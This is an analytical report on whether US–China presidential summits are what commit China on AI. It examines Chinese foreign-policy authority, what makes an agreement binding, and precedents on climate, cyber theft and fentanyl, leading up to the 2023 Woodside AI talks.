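# US–China presidential summits as the route to Chinese commitments on AI

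## How China makes commitments abroad, and what "binding" means

Since 2023, China and the United States have made a few joint commitments on artificial intelligence, most of them known by the place where the two presidents met. At Woodside, California, in 2023, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. In Lima in 2024, they agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI was on the agenda again when Xi met Donald Trump in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen during 2026. Lower-level officials met many times between these summits, but most of the commitments have come when the presidents met in person. Observers often conclude from this that only a leaders' meeting can commit China, and that what the leaders agree is binding. Whether either conclusion is right depends on who in Beijing has the authority to promise what, and on what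 "binding" means.

### Who can commit China

The Chinese Communist Party leads foreign policy and the state carries it out, an arrangement China's legislature wrote into the Foreign Relations Law of 2023. Article 5 puts foreign relations under the party's "centralized and overall leadership", and Article 9 gives a "central leading body for foreign affairs" the job of making policy, coordinating the other institutions and supervising their work (Xinhua, *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China*, 2023). Rudolf (2023), in *China's Foreign Relations Law*, identifies this body as the party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission and reads much of the law as codifying existing practice. Xi heads the commission. Its members include the ministries of foreign affairs, defence, commerce and state security, according to Sun (2022), in *Statement before the U.S.-China Economic & Security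 Review Commission*.

Below the commission, the formal work is divided. The state president represents the country, the State Council (China's cabinet) concludes treaties, the Central Military Commission runs military exchanges, and the Foreign Ministry conducts diplomacy and handles leaders' contacts with foreign leaders. Xi is both state president and chairman of the military commission. The State Council and the Foreign Ministry answer to the party, which he leads as general secretary.

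Xi's predecessors shared more decisions with other leaders. Sun describes a hierarchy that Chinese insiders outlined in 2011, in which ministries settled most procedural matters and the party's foreign affairs office under Dai Bingguo decided much of the rest. Only what Dai could not settle went to President Hu Jintao, and what Hu could not decide alone went to the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top handful of leaders. After the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Jiang Zemin called two enlarged meetings of that committee before deciding whether to change policy towards Washington. Under Xi, Sun finds a model built on his "sole authority" and has trouble imagining a committee member challenging his decisions. Part of Sun's evidence is a 2021 article by Yang Jiechi, then the top party diplomat, crediting Xi personally with China's foreign strategy. Party officials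 routinely write such praise, so it is weak evidence about any particular decision. Sun also notes that the party's foreign affairs office still has wide discretion over lesser procedural and operational questions. That would presumably include the agenda of a meeting on AI, but not a promise about nuclear weapons.

Party discipline keeps officials within these limits. The party's 2019 regulations on requesting instructions, published in Chinese on the party members' website 共产党员网, require members and party bodies to refer upward anything beyond their remit, as well as matters within it that have wide effects. They must remember that their authority is limited, but the same article also requires them to take responsibility for what is properly theirs, so they aren't supposed to refer every decision upward. Still, an official who asks too often wastes a superior's time, while one who promises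 the Americans too much breaks political discipline, so officials would probably rather ask too often.

According to the Council on Geostrategy (2023), a British think tank, Chinese negotiators work from a brief set by their superiors, with little or no room for initiative, and go back for a revised one when talks deadlock. The Diplomat (2018) warned European governments that many of the Chinese diplomats they met probably could not decide most issues and could only relay views to the commission. Xi has not rewarded independence either. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP, 2023) finds that he values diplomats' political loyalty above their professionalism.

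The ministries do more than relay decisions. Chatham House's *Who decides China's foreign policy* (2021) found that several central institutions with domestic economic and industrial briefs took an active part in setting the foreign policy agenda. A ministry can propose an AI dialogue, draft the words and argue against a rival ministry's version, but that does not mean it can approve the result.

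### Head-of-state diplomacy and the leaders' "consensus"

Chinese officials use the term "head-of-state diplomacy" for putting Xi's own meetings at the centre of foreign policy. The party-run newspaper Global Times gave the standard account in an editorial published as Xi left for Washington in September 2026. *Head-of-state diplomacy steers a constructive China-US relationship of strategic stability* (2026) called such diplomacy the "anchor" and "compass" of the relationship and told government departments on both sides to turn the leaders' agreed direction into specific policies. On this view, a summit comes near the beginning of a negotiation. According to Ma (2026), in *Trump and Xi Are Angling for Three Years of Stability*, Chinese leaders follow this order in practice, first settling the tone and a framework, with more room for negotiation afterwards. American presidents, by contrast,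 tend to want specific results at the summit itself.

Chinese officials use a stock phrase, "the important consensus between the two heads of state", to link their work to what the leaders agreed. On 24 September 2026, He Yadong, a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry, briefed reporters on a round of trade talks just held in the United States. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), he first described the negotiators as "guided by" this consensus, then discussed tariffs and the planned trade and investment councils, and added that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue within the same trade mechanism.

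For a Chinese official, the opening phrase gives the authority for everything after it. The Commerce Ministry uses it to show other ministries that it is acting with authority, and to show the Americans that Xi stands behind the talks. When the presidents have told their officials to negotiate on a named subject, those officials have a summit mandate. The trade round took place before the Washington summit had produced anything, so the consensus the phrase refers to must have come from an earlier contact between the leaders. The mandate lasted beyond the meeting that created it, and officials could act on it without waiting for the next one.

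But the phrase is broad. The September statement applied it to economic and trade issues in general, and nothing in the published wording shows that Xi had approved any particular position on AI. The verbs also vary, as Foreign Minister Wang Yi's briefing after the summit shows. In Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Wang said that the two presidents had "tasked" their law enforcement agencies with continuing to cooperate against transnational crime. On AI, they had agreed to "make good use" of the dialogue mechanisms and to prevent misuse together. That wording lets officials keep talking about AI, but it doesn't assign the work to a named agency or require them to produce anything.

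### Three senses of "binding"

A commitment is legally binding when it creates obligations under international law, as a treaty does. It is politically binding when it creates no legal duty but a leader has agreed to it in public and would face consequences for breaking it. It can also be binding inside China, whatever its status abroad, if ministries, the armed forces or companies treat it as an order. People who argue about whether a summit "binds" China often mean different things by the word.

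The legal route is the easiest to trace because both countries have written it down. China's 1990 law on concluding treaties, which the Foreign Ministry publishes in Chinese and English, covers treaties made in the name of the country or its government. The Foreign Ministry or another responsible department drafts the Chinese text, consulting as necessary, and the State Council examines it and decides. If the negotiators need to make important changes to the draft, it goes back to the State Council. The premier or the foreign minister signs the "full powers", the document authorising a representative to negotiate and sign, though neither needs one to act in person.

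Some agreements must be ratified after China signs them. These are political treaties, agreements on territory or extradition, agreements that conflict with Chinese law, and agreements that the parties have made subject to ratification. The State Council submits them to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for the legislature between its full sessions. If the Standing Committee approves, the state president ratifies the agreement, and the two governments exchange their instruments of ratification. Other agreements need only the State Council's approval, or just an entry in its records, and a ministry may conclude some in its own name. The Foreign Ministry then registers treaties and agreements with the United Nations.

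Rules in force since January 2023 require officials to report treaties involving vital national interests to the Communist Party's Central Committee before concluding them (Xinhua, *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties*, 2022). So Xi's approval matters here too, but on paper a summit isn't necessary, and the foreign minister could sign an agreement on AI incidents without either president present.

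In the United States, the president can ratify a treaty only after two-thirds of the senators present have consented. Most American international agreements are executive agreements, which don't need that vote. The president or an agency concludes them under the authority of a statute, an earlier treaty or the president's own constitutional powers, and they also bind the country under international law. The State Department's *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006) sets a common internal procedure for treaties and executive agreements.

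American officials also have a test for telling a binding agreement from a political one. Under the federal rules in eCFR's *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), the parties must intend to be legally bound, and the undertaking must be significant and specific enough for performance to be judged. An oral promise can qualify. A document's title doesn't decide its status, so calling it a "fact sheet" doesn't by itself make it non-binding. The rules' example of a text with only political weight is the Helsinki Final Act, the 1975 East–West declaration on European security, which was nonetheless important.

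The AI results of the Washington summit look political on this test. Each government published its own readout, or official account, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with the next exchange "by November 2026", while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" with the next exchange "in November 2026". Both governments promised to set up a communication channel for incidents. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Under the 1990 Chinese law, a bilateral treaty has equally authentic versions in Chinese and the other party's language, whereas these are separate announcements that use different names for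 their subject.

No other US–China AI commitment is publicly known to have taken the form of a treaty or binding executive agreement either. The results of the summits have reached the public as readouts, statements and fact sheets. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the Shenzhen understanding of November 2026 on human involvement in military decisions will work. A binding agreement would normally leave more of a record than a political text, since American law requires the executive branch to disclose binding agreements to Congress and Chinese law provides for registering them with the UN. Under the same US rules, a document recording the general outcome of a senior officials' meeting is usually left out of the formal submissions to Congress if the government publishes it within 30 days, though the leaders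 of the two foreign affairs committees can submit a written request for it.

A treaty would give the United States more than it has now, but perhaps less than it expects. Article 31 of China's Foreign Relations Law bars Chinese authorities from applying a treaty in a way that undermines sovereignty, national security or the public interest. Rudolf calls this the law's most concerning provision, because the terms are vague and Beijing's view of what counts as harm can shift. AI with military uses is clearly a national security matter, so Article 31 could limit how China applies a treaty on it.

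Political commitments have a different weakness because they depend on two particular people. Ma describes the relationship after the Beijing summit as a "principal-to-principal" model, in which the hardest questions go to Trump and Xi themselves, and expects it to hold only as long as both are politically strong at home. An American president who breaks a summit promise may lose the next meeting or Beijing's cooperation on trade, but a successor may feel no obligation to keep it. Chinese officials, however, are under pressure to keep a commitment that state media have published in Xi's name, since contradicting it means contradicting Xi.

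Outsiders find it hardest to see whether that pressure turns into an order. According to the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, party leaders use the Central Foreign Affairs Commission to make decisions, assign responsibilities and oversee the results. For a promise about weapons, the order would have to reach the armed forces through the Central Military Commission. Good evidence of an order would be a regulation, a named lead agency or a change in military procedure. A published statement of what the presidents agreed is not enough, because Xi can approve one for Washington without ordering anyone in China to act on it. He can also issue an internal order that foreigners never hear about.

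### Why the commitments come at summits

Analysts and officials have offered roughly three explanations for why China makes commitments at summits, though they seldom label them as this report does and seldom discuss AI in particular. The first explanation, authority, is that only Xi can make these commitments.

Biden's officials held this view and tested it. In September 2021, Biden telephoned Xi after months of meetings in which Chinese officials had seemed to be performing for the press. CBS News' *Biden calls Chinese President Xi Jinping about U.S.-China relationship* attributed the call to exasperation with lower-level officials who would not discuss substance. According to Axios' *Inside Biden's call with Xi*, an official told reporters that the aim was to "test the proposition" that talking at leader level would work better. According to the transcript of a briefing two months later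 (White House, 2021), discussions had become more substantive in some areas since the call, and engagement between leaders was essential "given the centralization of power in Xi Jinping's hands". Magnier reported in the South China Morning Post that Biden's Indo-Pacific coordinator also said that month that lower-level meetings had become less productive as Xi gathered power.

The administration was judging its own experiment, and the officials' silence is ambiguous evidence. They may have lacked the authority to talk or been told not to. What helped was a phone call, which counts against the view that China needs a summit.

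Trade talks suggest that Xi can delegate his authority. He Lifeng, a vice premier and Politburo member, led China's team at the Geneva tariff talks in 2025. Fortune (2025) judged that his political rank and the expertise of two vice ministers gave the team the authority and competence to hold its ground. The failure of an earlier trade deal shows that when communication with top leaders is poor, officials can draft a text but can't ensure that China commits to it. Officials had spent months on that deal before it collapsed in May 2019. According to New York Times reporting relayed by Fortune (2019), Xi and other leaders may not have seen a translated draft until the very last stages.

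The second explanation is that officials settle the substance in advance and their governments save it for the leaders to announce. "By the time the presidents get involved, the deals have already been struck," the former US Commerce Department official Nicole Lamb-Hale told Fortune (2019). She was describing normal trade diplomacy and complaining that Trump did it backwards, seeking a deal with the other leader and leaving officials to work it out. So the explanation may fit some presidents better than others. It arguably holds for at least the main slogan of the May 2026 Beijing summit, a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". *Beijing Did Not Simply “Write the Script”*, published in the newsletter Pekingnology, suggests this sequence as the most likely: Secretary of State Marco Rubio began with "strategic stability", Beijing wanted something broader, and Washington then added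 "fairness and reciprocity". That account is reconstructed from public statements and concerns the slogan rather than any AI text.

Others explain the same slogan as bargaining, in which Beijing offers talks or words at a summit in return for status or for concessions on another subject. The German Marshall Fund's *Beijing Wrote the Script* argues that the White House gave Beijing a diplomatic win of great symbolic value by repeating Xi's phrase. According to a commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), Trump sought visible deliverables before the midterm elections, while Beijing sought status and rules of conduct. American officials have long been wary of such trades. In the 2021 briefing, the Biden official said the administration "very much" rejected any linkage between cooperation on transnational problems and the wider relationship, which suggests that someone in Beijing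 had been linking them. For AI, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes avoiding a bargain by having the two sides swap technical practices without negotiating a text or including export controls.

The explanations lead one to expect different things before, between and after summits.

| | Authority | Timing | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
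| Does text exist before the summit? | Drafts may exist, but officials cannot close them without Xi's approval | Yes, in nearly final form | Perhaps, but Beijing holds back its agreement until it sees what it will get |
| Do talks survive without a summit? | Only within an existing mandate, or if Xi renews it by phone or through a trusted delegate | Yes; officials keep settling points and wait for a date to announce them | They stop and restart with disputes over chips, Taiwan or tariffs |
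| What changes hands? | Nothing need change hands | Nothing beyond a successful meeting | Status, favoured wording or a concession elsewhere |

One summit can fit more than one explanation. Xi may approve a mandate in the spring, officials may finish the text by August, and Beijing may still hold the announcement until Washington makes a concession on another issue. A nearly final text before a summit doesn't rule out the authority explanation, since Xi could have cleared it privately weeks earlier. Periods without a summit are a better test. If Chinese officials accept new AI commitments when no leader has told them to negotiate, the strict claim that only a presidential meeting can commit China is wrong.

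## Summit agreements before AI: climate, cyber theft and fentanyl, 2014 to 2022

Before AI was on the summit agenda, Xi and two American presidents announced Chinese commitments on carbon emissions, commercial hacking and fentanyl. Enough time has passed to check what China did about each. Officials had worked on all three before the presidents met, and the evidence that the summit itself changed Chinese behaviour is much stronger for fentanyl than for hacking.

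### The climate announcement of 2014

In Beijing on 12 November 2014, Xi and Barack Obama together announced new climate targets for their countries. According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* on the announcement, the United States would cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025. China agreed for the first time to a peak in its carbon dioxide emissions, around 2030 or earlier if possible, and would get around 20% of its energy from sources other than fossil fuels by 2030.

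The idea of a joint climate announcement came from the State Department. In Georgetown University's *Todd Stern* (2019), an interview with the former US climate envoy, Stern recalls Secretary of State John Kerry asking him in January 2014 what they should do next with China. One of Stern's staff suggested a joint announcement in November, when Obama would be in Beijing for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, a year before the UN climate conference in Paris. Stern doubted that Beijing would agree, because China had always negotiated alongside the developing countries. On a trip in February, he put the idea to his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, and Kerry raised it with Xi. The talks lasted about nine months and never leaked.

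For most of that time the Chinese side was interested but in no hurry. Obama wrote to Xi in March and raised the proposal again when they met in The Hague later that month, but American officials quoted in The Irrawaddy described Xi as noncommittal. That summer, according to Goodell in *How a deal was sealed*, Xie and Vice Premier Zhang Gaoli told the Americans that a deal might be possible, but not until 2015. Obama sent a second letter in September about what the two sides could deliver in November. Zhang then met Obama in New York and told him that Xi had decided to do the deal and wanted to announce it in Beijing around the time of the APEC summit.

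So the deal needed Xi's approval, but he gave it through an envoy, weeks before the summit and before the two sides had exchanged final numbers. Chinese officials presented their numbers only in the last week of October, at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency. When the Americans asked for a peak before 2030, the officials replied that the Standing Committee had cleared 2030. The authority explanation would predict this, since the negotiators had no power to change the figure.

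The Chinese negotiators had more freedom to compromise on the rest of the text. China already had an internal goal of 20% non-fossil energy but was reluctant to publish it. The Americans wanted it in the agreement because critics would otherwise say that China had promised to do nothing for 16 years. The Chinese negotiators agreed to include it the day before the summit began. They also accepted language about trying to peak early, and in return the text kept a distinction between the obligations of developed and developing countries. Officials had finished the agreement by the time Obama and Xi discussed it in private the next evening. The timing explanation fits this case too, and the date of the summit seems to have brought the deal forward from 2015.

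Leaders had done more of the bargaining themselves at the UN climate conference in Copenhagen in 2009. Obama walked unannounced into a room where Premier Wen Jiabao was meeting the leaders of India, Brazil and South Africa. By Stern's account, China agreed within about an hour to some international review of developing countries' emissions reports and to a requirement that those countries submit their pledges to the UN, both of which it had always refused. This wasn't a presidential summit, because Wen was premier, but it shows a Chinese leader changing position during a meeting, which neither Stern nor Goodell describes Xi doing in 2014.

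The 2014 text was cautious. ChinaFile's *Clearing the Air With a Sino-U.S. Climate Pact* quotes it as saying that China "intends" to reach peak emissions around 2030. The goal took on more weight in June 2015, when the Chinese government submitted it to the UN as part of its national contribution to the Paris negotiations. The submission repeated both summit goals and added two more, on forests and on carbon dioxide per unit of GDP. The White House's *U.S.-China Climate Change Cooperation Outcomes* (2016) later called the two countries' leadership a major contributor to the Paris Agreement. The agreement is a treaty, but it doesn't legally oblige a country to reach its own target.

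The pressure to reach the target comes mostly from inside China. In its 2015 submission, China said it would write climate objectives into its economic plans, divide up the targets and hold officials accountable for them. The State Council was still doing this in July 2026, when it issued an action plan for reaching the peak. According to Xinhua's *China issues action plan for carbon peaking during 15th Five-Year Plan period* (2026), the plan requires a non-fossil share of 25% by 2030, up from the 20% promised in 2014. The share was 11.2% when Xi and Obama made their announcement.

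China's emissions appear to have stopped growing well before the deadline. Myllyvirta (2026), in *China’s CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use*, finds that they peaked in March 2024 and then plateaued for more than two years, although they rose by 2% in the first quarter of 2026 before falling by 1% in the second. The Global Carbon Budget, an annual scientific estimate, projects a 0.9% fall for 2026 after two years of slow growth, according to People's Daily Online's *Nation's CO2 emissions set to decline as clean energy lead grows* (2026). The two estimates differ on whether emissions have grown since 2024. Emissions could still reach a new high before 2030, but for now China looks likely to meet the 2014 target.

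The summit deserves only part of the credit for this. Beijing also wanted cleaner air and, as its 2015 submission shows, greater energy security. More recently, electric vehicles and a crisis in the strait of Hormuz have cut its use of oil. *China's emissions fall as US scraps bedrock climate rules* (Schonhardt, 2026) reported that Chinese emissions dropped in the last quarter of 2025, just as Washington was dismantling its own regulations. If Beijing had made the promise purely in exchange for American cuts, it would have had a good excuse to drop it. Instead, it pledged in September 2025 to bring emissions 7–10% below their peak by 2035, according to HuffPost's *China's CO2 Emissions Haven't Risen For 18 Months, Analysis Finds*.

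In 2021 Xi announced that China would gradually reduce its coal consumption between 2026 and 2030, but the plans published in 2026 say only that consumption should "enter a plateau" in those years. Myllyvirta considers this less ambitious. Chinese officials can evidently rewrite one of Xi's promises in a planning document, presumably with his consent, even if they find it hard to contradict him openly.

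### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

China made its cyber commitment under more direct pressure. In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, for stealing trade secrets from American companies. Obama authorised sanctions for serious cyberattacks in April 2015. By late August, a few weeks before Xi was due in Washington, newspapers were reporting that the administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals.

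Meng Jianzhu came to Washington as Xi's special envoy from 9 to 12 September 2015, ahead of Xi's own visit. Meng was a Politburo member who ran the party commission in charge of the police and courts. He met the heads of the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, as well as Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. Because Meng was senior and represented Xi, the two governments could negotiate before Xi arrived.

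It is hard to tell how much Meng settled. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*, Obama publicly called the alleged theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop" four days after Meng left. On 21 September, Fortune (2015) still predicted a deal on cyber warfare that would leave out commercial theft. Either the governments had kept an agreement quiet or they reached one in the last few days.

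On 25 September 2015, with Xi beside him, Obama announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", according to a transcript published by the USC U.S.-China Institute. The pledge covered only theft meant to give companies a commercial advantage, not ordinary espionage. The two governments also set up a dialogue, due to meet twice a year, to review how quickly and how well each answered the other's requests for help with cybercrime. The United States imposed no sanctions on China during the state visit. That fits the bargaining explanation, except that China avoided a penalty rather than receiving a reward.

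The best-known compliance data come from the American security company FireEye. Its report *Redline Drawn* (2016) examined 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It counted 262 successful break-ins to organisations' networks between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. FireEye's monthly count of active intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Security executives and government advisers told Reuters that China appeared to be keeping its word (*Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S*, Fortune, 2016).

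FireEye's counts started dropping in mid-2014, more than a year before Xi and Obama made the pledge. Anyone who compares 2014 with 2016 and credits the summit with the difference is therefore including a decline that was already under way. The counts dipped further just before Xi's visit. FireEye thought Beijing might have arranged this to avoid embarrassment, but this dip also came before the pledge.

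FireEye offered other causes for the decline. Xi was centralising the military's cyber units and cracking down on officers who used state resources for their own ends. Security companies had exposed Chinese hacking in detail, and Washington had begun to indict people for it. The decline began around the time of the first indictments, so the American pressure that led to the pledge may also have caused the decline. The pledge could still have helped keep the numbers low after September 2015, but the data don't show how much of that was due to the pledge and how much to the other causes.

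The number of break-ins is also an imperfect measure of compliance. At least 13 of the groups broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe or Japan after the pledge. In the spring of 2016, three of them broke into the networks of four semiconductor companies, but FireEye saw no data leave. Another group had collected files on navigational software, which has both commercial and military uses, from an American technology company. An expert interviewed by The Cipher Brief said that China often worked through hired contractors, which makes the government's role hard to prove. FireEye could count only the break-ins it found through its own customers and investigations, so the count would also have fallen if hackers had become more careful.

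FireEye at least had no commercial reason to invent a decline in Chinese hacking. Smaller and shorter incidents hurt its business, and it cut its 2016 revenue forecast from at least $780 million to at most $728 million, according to International Business Times' *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs*.

American officials later accused China of breaking the pledge. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said Chinese activity had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The following month the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against technology service providers and their clients, alleging that they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the activity violated China's commitment. Beijing denied the allegations, and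 the men never stood trial, so no court has tested them. The two countries were by then in a trade war, which gave Washington a reason to publicise the charges and Beijing less reason to preserve goodwill.

### From a dinner in Buenos Aires to Chinese drug law

The fentanyl commitment has the clearest path from a leader's promise to a legal act. Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid 50 to 100 times as potent as morphine. Chemists can alter the molecule slightly to make a new drug that isn't on any list of banned substances. China had been adding these variants to its list one at a time, and each review could take a long time.

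Officials had made some progress on fentanyl between summits. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA)'s *China Announces Scheduling Controls Of Carfentanil And Other Fentanyl Compounds* (2017) reports that China controlled four fentanyl compounds from March 2017, and attributes the decision to continuing work between DEA and the Chinese government. Controls on two precursors, the chemicals from which traffickers make fentanyl, followed in February 2018, according to DEA's *China Announces Scheduling Controls On Two Fentanyl Precursor Chemicals* (2018). Obama and Xi had discussed fentanyl in 2016, which may have given the agencies some mandate, but the published decisions came from Chinese drug-control authorities.

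American officials wanted China to control all fentanyl-type drugs at once. On 1 December 2018, Trump and Xi agreed to a tariff truce over dinner in Buenos Aires after a G20 summit. The White House announced that Xi would make fentanyl a controlled substance and that people selling it to Americans would face China's maximum penalty. Caixin Global's *Xi Pledges to Control Drug That Killed 29,000 Americans Last Year* (2018) found Foreign Minister Wang Yi more restrained, speaking of closer cooperation on law enforcement and drugs, including fentanyl.

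Beijing still turned the promise into law in five months. On 1 April 2019 the Ministry of Public Security and two health agencies announced that they would add substances with a chemical structure similar to fentanyl's to the controlled list from 1 May (Zhang, 2019, *China to add fentanyl to controlled narcotics list*). Chemists could no longer escape the law by changing part of the molecule. The Los Angeles Times' *China to regulate all fentanyl drugs, keeping promise to Trump* (2019) added that the change could make it easier to prosecute dealers in China who had been exporting technically legal variants.

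Here the summit probably did make a difference. The agencies had been controlling drugs one by one for years, and the class-wide rule came soon after Xi's promise. Vanda Felbab-Brown, a specialist on illegal economies at the Brookings Institution, told NPR that Beijing was also looking for an area where it could still cooperate with Washington during the trade war (*China To Close Loophole On Fentanyl After U.S. Calls For Opioid Action*, WJCT). She questioned whether China had the will and capacity to enforce the rule, and Bryce Pardo, a drug policy researcher, pointed to a shortage of inspectors to take samples and have them analysed. But the rule took effect in the month the trade deal collapsed, and China did not withdraw it.

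But the ban did not cover all the precursors, a spokesman for the White House drug policy office said at the time, according to a New York Times report quoted by Conduit Street (2019). Over the following years, Mexican criminal groups made more and more of the fentanyl sold in the United States, largely from chemicals bought from Chinese suppliers. Many of those chemicals were legal in China or had legitimate uses. China had done what Xi promised, but the promise didn't mention the chemicals that the trade had moved to. By 2021 synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, were killing more than 70,000 Americans a year, against about 29,000 in the year before the Buenos Aires dinner.

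### What survived August 2022

Controlling the precursors would have required steady cooperation between the two countries' police, but Beijing suspended it in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Chinese forces began exercises around the island. On 5 August, *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) listed eight channels that Beijing was closing.

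| Cancelled | Suspended |
|---|---|
| Talks between theatre commanders | Cooperation on returning illegal immigrants |
| Defence policy coordination talks | Legal assistance in criminal matters |
| Meetings under the military maritime agreement | Cooperation against transnational crime |
| | Counternarcotics cooperation |
| | Climate change talks |

The Foreign Ministry does not run China's military exchanges or its police, so the decision almost certainly came from above the ministry. Several of these subjects mattered greatly to Washington and were unrelated to Taiwan. Beijing only had to refuse to meet to impose the linkage that the Biden administration had rejected.

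The measures stopped talks between officials but did not undo what China had already put into its own rules. China still controlled fentanyl-related substances as a class, because lifting the controls would have taken a new decision by Chinese agencies, and Beijing had little reason to make the drugs legal again. The carbon peak goal stayed in the national plans, which set targets that officials had to meet whether or not the talks continued. China's interest in clean energy did not depend on the talks either.

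The cyber pledge was much more fragile. Beijing had published no order to implement it, and the two governments had never agreed on how to measure compliance, so one could allege a breach and the other deny it. China also had less reason to keep the pledge once a general trade war replaced the threat of sanctions. The dialogue created in 2015 was not among those China cancelled or suspended in August 2022, because it had already stopped meeting.

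Climate talks were among the first of the suspended channels to resume. Xi and Biden met in Bali in November 2022, and Kerry, by then Biden's climate envoy, held talks with Xie in Beijing in July 2023. Kerry and Xie met again in California that November and produced a joint statement, which opens by recalling the presidents' meeting in Bali (reproduced in USC U.S.-China Institute, 2023). The military channels did not resume until the Woodside summit.

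## Woodside and the Geneva talks, 2023 to 2024

Xi and Biden met on 15 November 2023 at Filoli, an estate in Woodside, California, while in the area for that year's APEC summit. Afterwards Biden announced that the two countries would resume cooperation against the drug trade and direct military contact, and that experts from both governments would meet to discuss AI. The first two measures mostly restored channels that Beijing had closed in August 2022, but the officials responsible for the AI talks had no earlier dialogue to resume.

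### How AI reached the agenda

The Biden administration deliberately kept its list of priorities for Woodside short. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the President's Meeting with President Xi Jinping in Peru* (2024), a senior official recalled that it had focused on military contacts, drugs and AI, seeking "small steps forward to reestablish channels" in each.

Both governments had recently begun to regulate AI at home. China issued detailed rules on generative AI in July 2023 and the White House issued its first executive order on AI that October, according to the South China Morning Post (2024). Two weeks before Woodside, both had also signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risks from a summit in Britain.

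US export controls gave China another reason to want talks. Washington had restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022 and had updated the list a month before the presidents met, as the South China Morning Post's *China-US talks in Bangkok yield 'useful' discussions on Taiwan, other issues* recounts. On the eve of the summit, Bishop (2023) wrote in *Xi-Biden meeting expectations and propaganda preparations* that he had heard of a possible working group on AI, which the Chinese side also wanted to use to complain about technology controls. Chinese officials did complain about the controls at the Geneva talks six months later.

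If a newsletter writer knew about the working group beforehand, officials had probably agreed on it before the presidents met. Biden credited "several months of high-level diplomacy between our teams" in the White House's *The President's News Conference in Woodside, California* (2023). Such channels were also routine by then. Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks on AI* noted that the administration's recent dealings with China had produced working groups on economic and financial issues.

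This favours the timing explanation, though Xi's approval seems to have mattered too. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Xi and Wang Yi were convinced AI required some form of cooperation and "authorized it". But he thought they felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected a long process.

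For a few days the press expected far more than talks. On the Saturday before the summit, Patrick, Magnier and Wang's *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons* cited two unnamed sources who said the presidents were about to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons, such as drones, and in the control of nuclear warheads. Bishop wrote that he would be "shocked" by a pledge. According to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023), Matt Murray, the US ambassador to APEC, told reporters that he didn't expect an "agreement" on AI. Neither government announced one.

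The part about drones was always unlikely. According to Breaking Defense, China counts a weapon as autonomous only if no human oversees it and nobody can switch it off. A ban on those terms would have left out nearly everything an army might want to build. The nuclear part was closer to a real negotiation. In Lima a year later, Xi and Biden agreed on a sentence about human control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan (2026) writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that it took more than a year to negotiate. Work on it must therefore have begun by about the time of Woodside. Perhaps the newspaper's sources had heard of a proposal and mistaken it for a deal.

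Such a pledge was hard to get from other governments too. Two days before Woodside, Bonnie Jenkins of the State Department explained that the United States had removed a passage on human control of nuclear weapons from its international declaration on military AI because it feared the passage would discourage countries from signing.

### What each government said it had agreed

The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) each describe the AI result in one sentence.

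| | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| What the presidents did | "affirmed the need" to address risks and improve safety | "agreed to promote and strengthen dialogue and cooperation" in various areas |
| Subject | "the risks of advanced AI systems" and "AI safety" | "AI" |
| Form | "U.S.-China government talks" | "China-U.S. government talks on AI" |
| Place in the text | A paragraph of its own, after military contacts | A list that also includes a working group on drugs |

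The two sentences have little in common beyond "government talks" and AI. The Chinese ministry did not mention risk or safety. In its account, Xi called AI an emerging area of common interest, like climate change, and Biden offered to strengthen cooperation on it. Briefing reporters after the meeting, Wang Yi listed the AI talks under global governance, separately from the military and security results (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Wang Yi Gives a Readout on the Common Understandings and Outcomes*, 2023). The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the agreement a "modest deliverable" and found the Chinese statement the vaguer of the two.

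The vagueness was useful to Beijing. The White House's sentence described talks about dangerous AI systems, but the ministry's sentence let Chinese officials raise anything to do with AI, including the chips that Washington would not sell. In the Chinese readout, Xi also complained that export controls, investment screening and sanctions "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests". Biden said in the American readout that the United States would go on preventing others from using its advanced technology against its security.

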